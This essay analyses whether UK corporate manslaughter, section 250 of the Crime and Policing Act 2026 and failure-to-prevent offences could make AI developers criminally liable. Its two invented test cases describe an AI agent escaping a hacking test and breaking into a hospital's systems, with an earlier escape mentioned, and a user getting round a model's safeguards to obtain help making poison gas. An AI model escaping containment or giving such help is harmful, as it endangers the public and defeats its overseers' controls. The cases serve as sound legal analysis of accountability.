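# Corporate manslaughter and failure-to-prevent offences as models for AI developer liability

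## How a company can be guilty of a crime

Corporate manslaughter and the failure-to-prevent offences are crimes in UK law that only organisations can commit. An organisation commits corporate manslaughter (in Scotland, corporate homicide) when the way it runs its activities causes a death and falls grossly short of the care it owed. It commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone acting for it pays a bribe, helps a taxpayer evade tax or commits fraud, unless it can prove that it had proper procedures to prevent this. Parliament created the manslaughter offence in 2007 and the bribery, tax and fraud offences in 2010, 2017 and 2023 respectively.

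Parliament did not write any of them with artificial intelligence in mind. But an AI developer, meaning a company that trains advanced AI models and uses them itself or supplies them to others, may do serious damage through a system that no employee was controlling at the time. The law can prosecute the company but not the system, which is not a legal person. Parliament created both kinds of offence because, for most of the twentieth century, English courts could hardly convict a large company of any crime that required fault. Whether either kind, or a new offence combining parts of both, would suit AI developers depends partly on that difficulty.

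### The directing mind

Most serious crimes combine a guilty act with some personal fault, such as intention, dishonesty or gross carelessness. Within a company, only people can be at fault in this way. As Lord Haldane said in 1915, a corporation has "no mind of its own any more than it has a body" (quoted in Green, *The story of corporate manslaughter*).

The courts readily held companies guilty of crimes that require no fault. In 1902 they upheld the conviction of a grocery company whose assistant in Richmond had sold butter that was not what the customer asked for, treating the assistant's sale as the company's own. Horder (2025), in *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, connects this principle, called vicarious liability, with the rise of chain stores, which were replacing the single shopkeeper who served customers in person. English courts do not extend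 it to crimes that require fault.

The courts used the identification doctrine for crimes that require fault. Under this doctrine, a company is guilty only if a person who is its "directing mind and will", a phrase from Lord Haldane's 1915 judgment, is guilty. The leading authority is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), which began when a Tesco shop charged full price for washing powder that a poster offered at a discount. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves, but the House of Lords held that his failure was not Tesco's. According to the New Law Journal's summary of the ruling, only the board, the managing director or another controlling officer could act as the company.

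Even a chief executive might not count as a company's directing mind. SMB's *Taxi for “directing mind and will”! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026) recounts the failed prosecution of Barclays over a deal to raise capital. In 2018 a judge held that the bank's chief executive and finance director were not its directing mind for that deal, because board committees held the authority to approve it.

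### The Herald of Free Enterprise

In March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found failings from the crew up to the board. The man whose job was to close the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and managers ashore had turned down requests for a warning light on the bridge.

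Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O European Ferries (Dover), with gross negligence manslaughter, the common-law crime of causing death by a very serious breach of a duty of care. They established that a company could face such a charge, but they lost the case. To convict the company, they had to prove that a single person senior enough to embody it was guilty of manslaughter.

The courts refused to add several people's failings together to find a gross failure by the company when no one person's share was bad enough. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, traces this refusal through a case about the Herald inquest and a Court of Appeal ruling that followed the 1997 Southall rail crash, in which seven people died. A Scottish court took the same view.

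This protected large companies more than small ones. A director of a firm with ten employees may well have given the fatal order in person, whereas a director of a railway company almost never has. Roper reports that prosecutors indicted 30 companies in total for manslaughter at common law, and that courts convicted eight, all of them small. This 27 per cent conviction rate makes the old law look more effective than it was, because indictments were rare even when transport disasters were frequent. The Home Office accepted that convicting a large company was almost impossible.

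### Four ways round the problem

Legislatures and courts have found four main ways of convicting a company without a guilty director.

American federal courts took the most direct approach. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it had told them not to. The one real limit, which Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) stresses, is that the employee must have meant to benefit the company. The rule completely solves the problem of size, but it also allows a careful company to be convicted for what one disobedient clerk did.

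Under senior manager attribution, a company is still guilty through an individual's crime, but that individual can be less senior than the old rule required. The company commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. Britain adopted this rule for economic crimes in 2023 and for all crimes in 2026.

An offence of organisational fault does not require prosecutors to find a guilty individual. The Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reform, recommended such an offence in 1996, and a modified version became corporate manslaughter. According to the official notes to section 1 of the 2007 Act, liability depends on gross negligence in how the organisation runs its activities. The Crown Prosecution Service for England and Wales states in its guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*, that prosecutors may now add up the failings of several people, provided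 that senior management's share in them was substantial.

A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when it does not stop an "associated person" from committing a crime. That crime, called the underlying offence, is separate from the company's own. An associated person is an employee, agent, subsidiary or anyone else who performs services for the company. The company has a defence if it proves that its procedures were good enough.

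| Rule | Whose conduct counts | Where the fault lies | Who proves what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification doctrine (the older rule) | A person who is the company's directing mind and will | In that person | The prosecution proves that person's guilt |
| *Respondeat superior* (US) | Any employee acting in the course of the job | In the employee | The prosecution proves the employee's crime and the intention to benefit the company |
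| Senior manager attribution | A senior manager acting within actual or apparent authority | In the manager | The prosecution proves the manager's crime, seniority and authority; good procedures are no defence |
| Organisational fault (corporate manslaughter) | Everyone who runs the activity, with a substantial part played by senior management | In the way the organisation runs the activity | The prosecution proves every element |
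| Failure to prevent | Any associated person | In the associated person, for the crime; in the company, for its poor procedures | The prosecution proves the underlying offence; the company proves its procedures |

Corporate manslaughter is the only rule in the table under which a company can be convicted when no individual has committed a crime. This can matter when an AI system causes the harm, because there may be no individual offender. It hardly matters for most corporate wrongdoing, where somebody paid the bribe or falsified the accounts.

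### Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026

The newest and broadest of these rules is section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. It replaced a 2023 version that covered only economic crimes and that, according to Slaughter and May in May 2026, prosecutors had never used. If a senior manager commits a crime while using authority they have or appear to have, "the organisation also commits the offence". The rule isn't limited to listed offences, so in principle it covers everything from murder to speeding. Horder wonders whether a company would be guilty of bigamy if a manager bigamously married a business rival to cement a deal.

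A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are run, or in actually running them. Job titles are not decisive, and it is unclear what makes a part "substantial". Clyde & Co's *One way or another* (2026) points out that the official notes to the 2026 Act focus on how important the activity is to the organisation, while the CPS guidance on the near-identical words of the 2007 Act gives the example of a manager whose region is a substantial part of the business, which suggests size. The difference could decide a case against an AI developer. For example, the head of a twenty-person team that tests models for dangerous abilities runs a part of the company that is very small by headcount but very important by function.

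A manager acts within authority if the company authorised the kind of act through which the manager committed the crime, even if it did not authorise the crime itself. A finance director who lies in the accounts is acting within authority, because making statements about the accounts is part of the job.

Once the prosecution has proved those things, the company has almost no defence, even if its compliance procedures were excellent. It can be guilty even if the manager did not intend to benefit it. Slaughter and May gives the example of a manager who fraudulently diverts the company's money, where the company could in theory be guilty of fraud despite being the victim. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that a good compliance programme may still persuade a prosecutor not to charge. But for most non-economic crimes the prosecutor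 must either prosecute or do nothing, because the law does not allow a deferred prosecution agreement, the court-approved settlement that suspends a case while the company pays a penalty and meets conditions.

The rule applies to foreign companies as well as British ones. A company is not guilty, however, if all the conduct making up the offence took place outside the United Kingdom and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. For example, some offences apply to British citizens wherever they are. If a British citizen who manages a foreign company commits one of these offences abroad, the manager is guilty but the company is not, because it is not British.

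Section 250 is broad, but it creates no new offence. Clyde & Co calls it "parasitic" because it applies only when a manager has committed an offence. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the prosecution must prove every element of that offence, including any intention, knowledge or recklessness it requires. The manager must also be "an individual", so an AI system acting as a manager cannot make a company guilty through section 250.

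### Does it bring back common-law manslaughter?

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* created corporate manslaughter and, in section 20, abolished gross negligence manslaughter "in its application to corporations". Individuals can still commit gross negligence manslaughter, so section 250 raises the question of whether a company also commits it when a senior manager does.

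Several law firms think a company could now be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter through its senior manager. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) states this, and Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the route would attract prosecutors because they would not have to show that the company's management arrangements were deficient, but neither firm mentions section 20.

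They may still be right, because section 250 applies to any offence under the law of England and Wales, and gross negligence manslaughter is one. The two provisions can be reconciled if section 20 only stopped companies from being liable at common law, and section 250 now makes them liable by statute. Horder read the bill in much this way in 2025, and disliked the result. He gave the example of a well-run ferry company whose senior manager, drunk and exhausted, presses the wrong button for the bow doors and falls asleep. The company has not committed corporate manslaughter, because nothing is wrong with the way it manages its activities, but the new rule would make it guilty of manslaughter through him. Horder called for an amendment, but Parliament passed the clause unchanged.

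However, section 250 may not have undone section 20. Section 20 deals specifically with this crime and these defendants, and courts are slow to find that a later, general statute has implicitly overridden an earlier, specific one. Section 250 lists the provisions it repeals, all of them from the 2023 Act, and section 20 is not among them. The official notes to section 20 also state that future prosecutions for corporate manslaughter would fall under the 2007 Act, which includes Parliament's limit concerning senior management. Both readings are reasonable, and until a court chooses between them, a prosecutor who relied on section 250 alone would be taking a serious risk. The position is simpler in Scotland, where the same notes confirm that section 20 left the crime of culpable homicide unchanged, so nothing there prevents section 250 from applying.

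### Two invented cases

Two examples will help to test these rules on AI. Both are pure inventions.

In the hospital case, a developer in California is testing a new AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent's task is to break into a simulated computer network. Someone has left the test connected to the internet, and the agent breaks into the computers of a real hospital in Leeds and locks the staff out of them. Two patients die because their treatment is delayed. A month earlier, engineers had warned the company's head of testing that another agent had escaped from the same test environment, but she kept to the schedule. Nobody at the company wanted the hospital break-in or knew about it while it was happening.

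In the misuse case, a man in Birmingham has an ordinary subscription to the public model of another Californian developer. Over several weeks he gets substantial help from it in making a poison gas, including correcting mistakes he had been unable to fix. He releases the gas in a railway station and kills nine people. The company had put the model on sale even though its own testers had found that a persistent user could get round the safeguards.

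Section 250 helps little with either. The natural charge in the hospital case is hacking. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists computer misuse among the crimes that a company can now commit through a senior manager, but for cases where the manager directs or authorises the intrusion, and nobody did so here. The remaining basis for a charge is the head of testing's own carelessness. If it was bad enough for gross negligence manslaughter, the prosecution would still have to show that she counts as a senior manager and then win the argument about section 20. Even then, the territorial exclusion might prevent a conviction. She did everything in California, and section 20 means that a company cannot commit gross negligence manslaughter by its own conduct, so both halves of the exclusion seem to be met, unless a court treats the agent's activity on the hospital's computers as part of the conduct.

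In the misuse case, the poisoner is clearly guilty, but the poisoner is the developer's customer, and section 250 attributes to a company only the crimes of its senior managers. To use section 250 against the developer, a prosecutor would need to prove that one of those managers had committed an offence by releasing the model.

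## Which deaths count as corporate manslaughter

To convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter, the prosecution must prove that the offence covers it, that it owed the dead person a duty of care, and that the way it managed its activities grossly breached that duty and caused the death. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, and the person must have suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom. An AI developer could avoid conviction before a jury considers how badly it behaved, either because it owed no duty of care to the person who died or because someone else's decision came between its carelessness and the death.

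### Who can commit the offence

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* covers corporations, police forces, the government departments named in a schedule, and any partnership, trade union or employers' association that employs people. A corporation is "any body corporate wherever incorporated", so the offence applies to a developer registered in Delaware. The Act does not require a foreign company to have an office, staff or customers in the UK, although the CPS guidance refers to companies "operating in the UK". The Act also covers charities that are companies, and NHS trusts, which are corporations created by statute.

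A large developer is usually a group of companies. One may train the models while another, in a different country, sells access to them. The CPS tells prosecutors to consider separately whether each company owed the dead person a duty and grossly breached it. Several companies can be guilty over the same death, but prosecutors cannot combine one company's duty with another's carelessness. For example, if only the British sales company owed a duty and only the American parent that trained the model was careless, neither is guilty.

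### A duty borrowed from negligence law

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure someone. It comes from the law of negligence, the part of civil law under which people injured by carelessness claim compensation. Drivers owe this duty to other road users, for example, and doctors owe it to their patients. Section 2 of the 2007 Act lists the negligence duties that count. They are the duties an organisation owes:

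- to its employees and others who work for it or perform services for it
- as the occupier of premises
- in connection with supplying goods or services, whether or not anyone pays for them
- in connection with construction or maintenance
- in connection with any other activity it carries on commercially
- in connection with using or keeping "any plant, vehicle or other thing"
- to people in custody and certain other kinds of detention.

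The Act creates no new duties, so a developer can commit corporate manslaughter only if it already owed the person who died a duty of care under negligence law. Breaking health and safety legislation does not satisfy this requirement, but the jury must consider any such breach when deciding how serious the failure was.

Strict liability for a defective product, under which an injured person need not prove carelessness, is not enough for corporate manslaughter. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the 1987 product liability statute currently applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, and that the Law Commission intends to review this. If Parliament extended the statute to software, people injured by AI could more easily claim compensation, but corporate manslaughter would not cover any more deaths.

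Selling access to a chatbot is clearly the supply of a service, and the Act's wording also covers free access. A model that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run is harder to classify. Pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under current product liability law, according to Whittaker. A developer that only publishes a file may not be supplying a service either.

For a commercial developer this hardly matters, because the Act also covers any other commercial activity. According to the official notes to the Act, Parliament had businesses such as farming and mining in mind. Training and testing a model should qualify even before its release, since the developer does both to create something to sell. A university that published a model free of charge might fall outside both categories.

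Prosecuting such a university might depend on the words "plant, vehicle or other thing". According to the official notes, Parliament included this category to catch public bodies that use equipment without trading or supplying a service. Servers are clearly things that an organisation uses or keeps. Whether the model running on them is also a "thing" is less certain, because courts tend to read general words in light of the specific ones before them, and plant and vehicles are both physical. A prosecutor could try to avoid this problem by describing the activity as using the servers.

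None of these three categories requires the dead person to have been a customer, because the duty need only arise "in connection with" the activity. A developer also could not rely on terms of service in which a user accepted the risks. For this offence, section 2(6) sets aside any rule that denies someone a duty of care because they accepted a risk or were breaking the law together with the defendant. A commercial developer will therefore rarely be able to argue that its activity falls outside the categories, and will have a much better chance of arguing that it owed the dead person no duty.

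### A question for the judge

The judge decides whether the duty existed and any facts that question depends on, whereas in an individual's trial for gross negligence manslaughter, according to CPS guidance, the jury decides whether the facts establish a duty.

According to the official notes, the facts a judge must find to decide whether there was a duty of care will generally be uncontroversial, such as whether the victim was an employee. In an AI case, they could be the most disputed facts. Whether a developer owed a duty to a stranger may depend on what it could have foreseen, and therefore on its test results, its engineers' warnings and its knowledge of earlier incidents. The jury would need much of the same evidence to decide whether the breach was gross, but it will not reach that question if the judge rules that there was no duty.

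### The Jurisdiction Taskforce on developers' duties

Few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts, so a judge would have little precedent to follow. The most thorough guidance is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led group, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The statement is not binding, but Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind it, notes that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. It covers civil claims over unintended harm, which matter to corporate manslaughter because the 2007 Act takes its duties of care from civil law.

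In the Taskforce's view, a duty is harder to establish the further a company is from the person harmed. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes one of the Taskforce's examples, software that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to spot and would cause harm. It is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks.

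The developer of a foundation model, the general-purpose model on which other companies build such products, is less exposed. The Taskforce thought this developer was unlikely to owe a duty over uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Because these models have so many uses, it may be difficult to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one.

But some uses are easy to foresee, and the developer may well owe a duty in those cases. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) connects this point with *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case that was still in progress in July 2026. The claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised him over a hundred times to consult crisis resources. If a similar death happened in Britain,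 the duty would probably be easier to establish than in most AI cases, because the victim would be the developer's own user and it is foreseeable that people in distress will talk to chatbots.

The Taskforce treated harm from an AI system acting by itself very differently from harm by a criminal who misuses one. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's finding that it was "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be held responsible for a system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on what the system could do, how autonomous it was and how closely it was, or should have been, supervised. Pinsent Masons concludes that a developer's exposure to liability grows with the autonomy of its system.

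This may be too simple, because A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also expected courts to have difficulty holding AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. The two views are compatible if the difficulty is foreseeability, since a system that chooses its own methods is harder to predict. Liability would then depend heavily on how broadly the court described the "kind" of act. A developer that built an agent to break into computers could foresee that the agent might break into the wrong ones, even though almost no one could foresee that it would attack a particular company's payroll system on a particular night.

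For misuse, the Taskforce compared AI developers with knife manufacturers. A manufacturer knows that some people will use its knives in violent crimes, but it is not generally liable for the injuries. AI developers and deployers are similarly unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or they wrongly failed to use their power to stop the misuse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) adds that a system with suitable safeguards would not normally count as obviously dangerous. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be.

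A developer could also owe a duty if it created a "source of danger" by building a system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm misuse could do. The Taskforce considered this "not impossible" but expected such cases to be rare.

A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. The firm also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap knowing that it would probably go to a Bangladeshi yard with dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal let the claim continue because it was at least arguable that the broker had created a source of danger and so owed a duty. A&O Shearman still expects such duties to be very rare for general-purpose models, because courts are reluctant to impose a duty to an indefinite class of people.

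Another weakness of the comparison with knives is that a manufacturer loses control of a knife when it sells it, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor each conversation and cut off a user. That developer is therefore much more likely to have been able to prevent the misuse. A developer that publishes a model for download gives up most of that control and is closer to the knife manufacturer, although it knows that nobody will be able to withdraw the model later.

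### Public bodies and medical AI

Sections 3 to 7 of the 2007 Act exempt many state activities. A public authority's decision on a matter of public policy, such as how to allocate resources, cannot give rise to the offence, and neither can certain military and police operations in which officers or troops face attack. The exemptions for statutory inspections, most other policing, emergency responses, child protection and probation are only partial. For example, a public body that carries out an inspection can still be guilty if its gross mismanagement kills one of its own employees.

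A regulator set up by Parliament to inspect AI models would be exempt if it carelessly approved one that later killed members of the public, but the developer would not. Private companies can benefit from one exemption, for "exclusively public functions", which only the Crown's powers or a statute can authorise. According to the official notes, an activity does not qualify merely because it requires a licence, so licensing advanced AI would not give developers this protection. A developer might have it if it carried out such a function for the government, such as part of a military operation, but probably not if it merely sold software to the armed forces, because that is an ordinary commercial activity.

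The offence can apply to medical treatment, even in an emergency, but not to decisions about the order in which to treat patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* (2024), a paper from the University of Bristol, applies both gross negligence manslaughter and corporate manslaughter to a case in which a clinician uses an AI system's output and the patient then dies. It argues that everyone concerned should consider the risk of conviction before a health service adopts such a system. The clinician is most obviously at risk for the individual offence, and the clinician's employer for the corporate one. Both clearly owe the patient a duty of care, but whether the developer does is open to argument.

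A hospital's civil liability is wider than its criminal liability. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. A&O Shearman explains that the trust could have to pay compensation even if it took all reasonable steps, because the law does not let it delegate the duty it owes its patients. The trust would not be guilty of corporate manslaughter on those facts. According to the official notes, an organisation is not liable when its management of an activity included reasonable safeguards and a death happened anyway.

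### Causing the death

Under the CPS guidance, the breach must have made a "more than minimal" contribution to the death, but it need not be the only or main cause. When the prosecution relies on something the organisation failed to do, it must also prove that the victim would otherwise have survived, or at least would not have died at that time or in those circumstances. Most cases against AI developers would probably be of this kind, since the company would typically be accused of failing to test, monitor or shut down its system.

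It may be hard to know what a model would have done if its developer had been more careful. The Taskforce described several ways civil courts can help a claimant with this problem. In *Fairchild* (2002), the limits of science made it impossible to prove whose breach had caused a disease, so the House of Lords accepted proof that a breach had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggested that courts might treat the opacity of AI similarly. Mandagere explains that if a developer should have kept records but did not, a court may also judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the developer's critically.

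The CPS states that the special rules for industrial disease do not apply to corporate manslaughter, and the prosecution must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. Missing records are therefore more likely to help a developer in a criminal court than in a civil one. The Law Gazette reports that the statement's drafters warned of "liability gaps" even in civil law, when claimants cannot prove causation because an autonomous system made the decision.

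Experiments could fill some of these gaps. For example, experts could add the missing safeguard and give the model the same inputs a thousand times. If it behaved safely 700 times, a civil court might well find that the safeguard would probably have prevented the death, but a criminal court would still have reasonable doubt. If it behaved safely 998 times, that would be strong evidence in either court, provided the experts had reproduced the original conditions.

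Another person's decision can also break the link between the breach and the death. The official notes say only that "intervening acts may break the chain of causation in certain circumstances", leaving the details to the general criminal law. In the leading case, *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject himself. Courts apply the same principle when a third person freely and deliberately kills the victim, knowing what they are doing. The principle does not protect the defendant if that person was, for instance, a small child or acting under duress.

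The principle may also give way when the defendant's duty was to prevent the act that happened. The CPS guidance discusses failures to protect someone from self-harm, and whether the person would have survived if the organisation had done its duty. This suggests that a suicide does not always break the chain of causation. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a developer with a duty to stop criminals from misusing its model should not escape liability because a criminal misused it. However, extending this reasoning from prisoners or patients in an organisation's care to any customer who decides to commit murder would be a large step.

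An AI system's action should not break the chain of causation in this way, because the law does not treat the system as a person responsible for its choices. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce compared autonomous AI with a child, whose actions do not usually break the chain even when they are deliberate. A developer could still argue that its system's action was too extraordinary for the company to be held responsible, but this would be difficult if the system had done something similar before.

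### Where the harm happens

Under section 28 of the 2007 Act, the offence applies wherever the company made its mistakes, provided the victim sustained the fatal harm in the United Kingdom, in its territorial sea or on a British ship, with similar provision for aircraft and hovercraft. The Act therefore covers a fatal injury in Britain caused by an AI system in California, but not one in France caused by an AI system after a grossly careless decision by staff in the company's London office.

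A death counts only if the fatal injury happened in the UK, wherever the victim died. The CPS says a British holiday company therefore cannot be guilty if a customer is fatally injured abroad, even if serious failings at its UK offices played a substantial part. According to the official notes, Parliament modelled the rule on the existing law of homicide, under which the courts can try a case if the victim was injured in the UK and died elsewhere.

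This rule is simpler and broader than the territorial rule in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which may protect a foreign company whose managers did everything abroad. But it suits local accidents better than disasters that cross borders. If one failure by a London developer killed ten people in Britain and ten thousand elsewhere, a jury could convict the company only for the ten deaths in Britain.

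### The two invented cases

In the hospital case, an AI agent escaped from a test and locked a Leeds hospital's staff out of their computers, and two patients died. The developer is a corporation and was testing the agent commercially, and the patients suffered the harm in the UK.

The developer would probably owe the patients a duty of care, though it would object that it cannot owe one to everyone who depends on a computer. A driver owes a duty to whoever happens to be on the road, and the developer was likewise running a dangerous activity. It had built the agent to break into networks, and its engineers had already warned of an earlier escape. A break-in of this general kind was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted that the target would be a hospital in Leeds.

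The prosecution would find causation harder. It could show that the agent would not have reached the hospital if the company had stopped the tests. Poor backups at the hospital would not help the developer much, because the developer's breach need not be the main cause of death. But the prosecution must also prove, for each patient, that prompt treatment would have prevented death at that time. Doctors may be able to say only that a very ill patient would probably have lived longer, which is not enough. If the medical evidence does prove causation, the case will probably depend on whether the head of testing counts as senior management and whether her decision reflects the way the company was run.

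In the misuse case, where a man made poison gas with the help of a public model, the developer is also a corporation, it was supplying a service, and the nine victims died in Britain. The model's help also seems to have made a difference, since it corrected mistakes he had been unable to fix. The prosecution need only prove that without this help, these people would not have died when and how they did, even if the developer argues that the man could have used a competitor's model.

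Establishing a duty of care would be much harder. The prosecution would argue that the developer had created a source of danger, because its testers knew that a persistent user could get round the safeguards, and that it had several weeks to notice what the customer was doing. These facts are stronger than most prosecutors could hope for, but the model was general-purpose and had some safeguards, and the victims were strangers whom the customer had chosen to kill. On the Taskforce's reasoning, a judge would probably rule that the developer owed them no duty.

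If the judge did find a duty, the poisoner's decision would probably break the chain of causation, because he was an adult who knew what he was making and what it would do. The developer would therefore probably be acquitted without the jury having to decide whether it was grossly careless to sell the model after its testers' findings.

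## How bad the failure must be, and whose failure it must be

To convict a developer of corporate manslaughter, the prosecution must prove that the company owed the victim a duty of care, that its breach of that duty caused the death, that the breach was gross, and that senior management played a substantial part in it. The jury decides the last two points, and both are difficult in AI cases. Parliament has passed no statute dedicated to the safety of advanced models, so jurors would have to find a standard elsewhere for judging whether a breach was gross. Senior management's part is difficult to establish because a fatal decision may come from a small team, or from no human at all.

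### What makes a breach gross

Under section 1 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, a breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". Carelessness that would be enough to win a civil claim may not be nearly bad enough to count as gross. In a 2005 paper on the draft bill, the government described the offence as "targeted at the worst cases of management failure".

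According to the CPS, judges commonly add to the statutory words by directing juries in the language of gross negligence manslaughter, particularly that of *R v Adomako* (1994), in which an anaesthetist failed to notice that his patient's oxygen supply had become disconnected. Jurors may hear that the breach must be "truly, exceptionally bad", or so bad that it amounts to a crime. The second phrase is circular, because jurors are to convict of a crime if they think the conduct was criminal. The *Adomako* wording also changes the question slightly, from how the conduct compares with a standard, as in the statute, to whether it deserves punishment. A juror might accept that an AI developer fell far below what experts recommended, but still hesitate to call it criminal because the technology was new and the experts disagreed.

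Under section 8, jurors must consider whether the organisation failed to comply with any health and safety legislation relating to the alleged breach and, if it did, how serious that failure was and how much risk of death it created. They may consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" in the organisation encouraged or tolerated the failure. They may also take account of official health and safety guidance and anything else they think relevant.

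The prosecution does not have to prove that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, as it would against an individual charged with gross negligence manslaughter. The CPS's reason is that a company is inanimate and cannot foresee anything. The prosecution also does not have to prove that anyone in the company was reckless, although recklessness near the top would be strong evidence of a gross breach. This could matter in an AI company where knowledge is spread across teams. One team may know that users can get round a safeguard, and another that the monitoring system is switched off for repairs, while nobody knows both. The company can still be guilty for organising itself so that nobody connected the two facts. Foreseeability is still relevant to the judge's earlier ruling on the duty of care.

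Expert witnesses often supply the standard. In a typical industrial case, one expert may explain how to do the dangerous job safely, and another may explain how a company should supervise its staff. The CPS warns that experts may not simply assert that the failings were gross, though they may say how far the company fell short and give the jury benchmarks.

### What the Lion Steel prosecution proved

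Lion Steel made lockers at two factories in north-west England and employed about 140 people. In May 2008, seven weeks after the 2007 Act came into force, Steven Berry, a maintenance man, went onto the roof of the Hyde factory to deal with a leak. He fell 13 metres through a fragile rooflight and died. The company eventually pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter, so no jury ruled on whether its breach was gross, but the judge explained in unusual detail at sentencing why he thought it was.

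The prosecution relied heavily on six years of letters and reports from the company's insurers, brokers and safety consultants. DWF's *Lion Steel* (2012) warns other companies that such reports can help convict them, even though a director of the insurance brokers admitted in cross-examination that the warnings in these reports are often "hyped up" to make clients pay attention.

These letters helped the prosecution much less than one might expect from their number. In *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited*, the judge (Gilbart, 2012) found that no insurer or broker had ever said that the company's way of repairing the Hyde roof was unsafe. The insurer had never refused cover because of it, and after a visit in 2007 had described safety at the site as acceptable, subject to improvements unrelated to the roof. The judge thought that much of this evidence clouded "a very straightforward issue".

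A man without training as a roofer was working alone on a fragile roof, with no harness and no barriers to stop him taking a short cut. The danger was obvious. Official guidance warned about this kind of roof, and in 2006 an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, had told the company to put up warning notices. Training, boards, barriers and a harness would not have cost much. The company did have a system for keeping workers off the fragile areas, and the prosecution's own expert accepted that such a system could be proper. The breach was still gross because the company "did far less than was required".

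In an earlier ruling in the case, Gilbart explained why the history of a danger matters. The Act does not apply to anything a company did before April 2008, and Lion Steel argued that the court should ignore earlier events. Gilbart responded by imagining two companies whose lifting gear fails and kills someone. One had been warned about the gear every six months for four years, and the other was first warned three months before the accident. He thought it "entirely unrealistic" to treat them alike. A jury could therefore use events before April 2008 to decide what managers knew and how bad their later inaction was, but could not treat those events as part of the offence itself.

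Other cases follow the same pattern. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) records that Cotswold Geotechnical, the first company convicted under the Act, had ignored official advice about unsupported pits before one collapsed on a geologist. Kingsley Napley (2023) describes a later case in which an inspector told a company in 2014 that a home-made cage on its telehandler, a forklift with a long arm, was below safety standards. The fatal incident in 2019 involved a similar metal basket.

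### What a jury would measure a developer against

The failure in Lion Steel was easy to judge because regulators had been publishing guidance on fragile roofs for years. An AI developer's lawyers would point out that nobody has published equivalent guidance on testing AI agents.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks that their business creates. It is not limited to physical workplaces or particular technologies, and an employer can break it even if no one is hurt. If a developer working in Britain has broken it, the jury must take that into account. A developer whose staff and servers are all in California may be outside the Act.

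The definitions in the 2007 Act also keep most AI safety rules out of the first two categories in section 8. "Health and safety legislation" means British or Northern Irish legislation, so a breach of Californian or EU law does not count. "Health and safety guidance" means guidance from an authority that enforces health and safety legislation, so a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but does not enforce such legislation, would not qualify. Jurors can still consider all of this material under the provision for other relevant matters, but the Act does not require them to. If a British statute on AI safety dealt with health and safety, jurors would have to consider any relevant breach of it, and its regulator's codes would count as guidance, even if the statute did not mention manslaughter.

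For now, the most important document would probably be the developer's own safety framework, a usually public policy on which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The CPS lists a failure to follow the organisation's own written procedures among the evidence a jury may use. A framework also helps the prosecution rebut two common defences, because a company that promised in writing to run a test before release can hardly say that nobody had thought of the test or that it was impractical. But the framework does not set the legal standard. Breaking a promise to do more than anyone could reasonably expect might not be grossly careless, and a developer might keep every promise in a framework that was far too weak.

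Codes and public commitments show what a wider group considered reasonable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Such a code is much better evidence against a company that signed it than against one that refused, although an expert could judge both by it.

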